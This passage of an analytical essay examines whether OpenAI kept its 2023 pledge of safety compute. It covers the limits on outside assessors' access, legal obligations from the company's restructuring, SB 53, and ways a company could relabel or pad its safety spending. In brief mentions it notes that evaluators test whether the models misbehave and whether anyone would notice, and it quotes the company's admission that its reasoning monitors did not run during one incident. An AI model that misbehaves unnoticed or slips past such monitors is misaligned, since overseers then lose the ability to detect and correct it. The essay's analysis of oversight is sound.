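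Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its staff, they have to inform OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) added that OpenAI often gets to approve the assessors' own team members too. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.)

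OpenAI answered that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, called the access "deep", and it may well be, because the assessors will see unreleased models, training records and other material that companies rarely show outsiders.

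"Deep" and "employee-like" are different claims. "Employee-like" is vague, since employees at a large company don't all have the same access, but most can talk to a colleague without asking the company first. Transluce, which has little reason to understate its access, wrote that it was "not comparable" to an employee's. I think the first phase therefore fails to meet Altman's promise on any ordinary reading. OpenAI could still meet it in a later phase, and Transluce expects broader access in early 2027.

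The November agreements may satisfy a different promise. OpenAI wrote that the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which it agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Mowshowitz noticed that the company mentioned the accord but left out Altman's pledge. An executive and a critic could therefore disagree about whether OpenAI had kept its word on outside assessors because they were thinking of different promises.

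Mother Jones quoted METR's view that outside experimenters should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have". An outsider with that much access could probably measure safety compute herself by adding up the GPU-hours in the scheduler's records.

### What the law requires

OpenAI's most specific legal obligations of this kind come from its 2025 restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware let the company become a public benefit corporation in return for 20 concessions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report signed by members of two advocacy groups, goes through them point by point. OpenAI has to publish a report on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, and its leaders have to meet the attorneys general regularly. California's attorney general can also hire experts at the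 non-profit's expense.

None of the concessions described there requires OpenAI to publish how much compute or how many staff it gives to safety. One comes fairly close by requiring the company to give the non-profit the people and resources it reasonably needs. Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Safety and Security Committee, whose members are part-time, has dedicated staff to help oversee the company. It calls for the annual report to give specific numbers for the committee's resources so that outsiders can track them from year to year. The same reasoning applies to safety research, and nothing in the concessions would stop OpenAI from adding figures for safety compute and staff. As of September 2026, the company hadn't published its first annual report.

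It is less clear whether California's AI safety law, SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or the EU's AI rules require any such figure from AI companies. SB 53 could still make such a figure enforceable. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, and it faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the framework. A company that wrote a minimum amount of safety compute into such a framework might have to pay a penalty for missing it. OpenAI made its 2023 pledge in a blog post, and breaking that pledge carries no similar penalty.

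A lawsuit may produce the figures sooner. California sued OpenAI in the week of the November announcement. ITPro reported that the attorney general, Rob Bonta, accused the company of an internal culture that puts "growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". Compute budgets would be good evidence for or against that accusation, and each side in an American civil case can usually demand relevant documents from the other. But a judge might seal them, and the public would then learn only what came out in court.

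### Objections to disclosure

Companies can object that these figures are trade secrets. A competitor who knew the number, types and delivery dates of OpenAI's chips could estimate when its next model would be ready. This is a good reason to keep current details private, but a much weaker reason to hide the base from July 2023, which is more than three years old, since OpenAI has grown many times over since then. Friar has already published OpenAI's total compute for 2023 in gigawatts.

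For more recent figures, a company could publish a range, saying whether alignment research used less than 5%, 5–10%, 10–20% or more than 20% of the base. This would reveal little to a competitor but would be enough to test a claim that the true share was 1–2%. A range is less useful when the true share is close to the promised figure, since "10–20%" covers both a serious shortfall and a near miss. In that case, an auditor could inspect the exact records and publish only whether the company had reached the promised amount. The auditor would have to state the base, the purpose and the period, or the finding would be as vague as the claims it was meant to check.

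*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explores cryptography and special hardware that could protect both the company's model and the evaluators' tests. An audit of compute is simpler, because the auditor has no secret tests to protect and doesn't need access to the model.

Relabelling is a more serious problem because once outsiders track a company's safety share, the company has a reason to move other work into that category. Suppose a company uses 5% of its compute for safety research two years in a row, while its monitoring grows from 9% to 10%. If it starts counting monitoring as safety in the second year, it can announce that its safety share has tripled from 5% to 15%. Fixed definitions would prevent this. If the company has a good reason to change a definition, it can recalculate the earlier year under the new one, and readers will see a rise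 from 14% to 15%.

Even with fixed definitions, a company could reach a target by running pointless jobs and labeling them as safety work. An auditor could catch some of these by picking jobs at random and asking the people who ran them what they learned. A determined company could probably still get away with it for a while, but it would have to pay for the chips, which costs more than changing a definition.

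The last objection is correct. Compute and staff are inputs, and a company can spend heavily on safety and still build dangerous systems. OpenAI had software to monitor its models' reasoning before the Hugging Face attack, but Not For Private Gain quotes the company's admission that the monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". Nobody could have learned that from a figure for safety compute or safety staff.

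For that reason, eSafety also asked X about results. After the takeover, X's median time to respond to a report of hateful conduct rose from 10 to 12 hours for tweets and from 16 to 28 hours for direct messages. These figures reflect users' experience better than the number of engineers does, though they don't prove that the staff cuts caused the delays. Apollo and METR will also be looking at results when they test whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether anyone would notice. Their findings could show that the models are safer or more dangerous than one would expect from OpenAI's spending, but they couldn't show whether the company kept a promise about compute.
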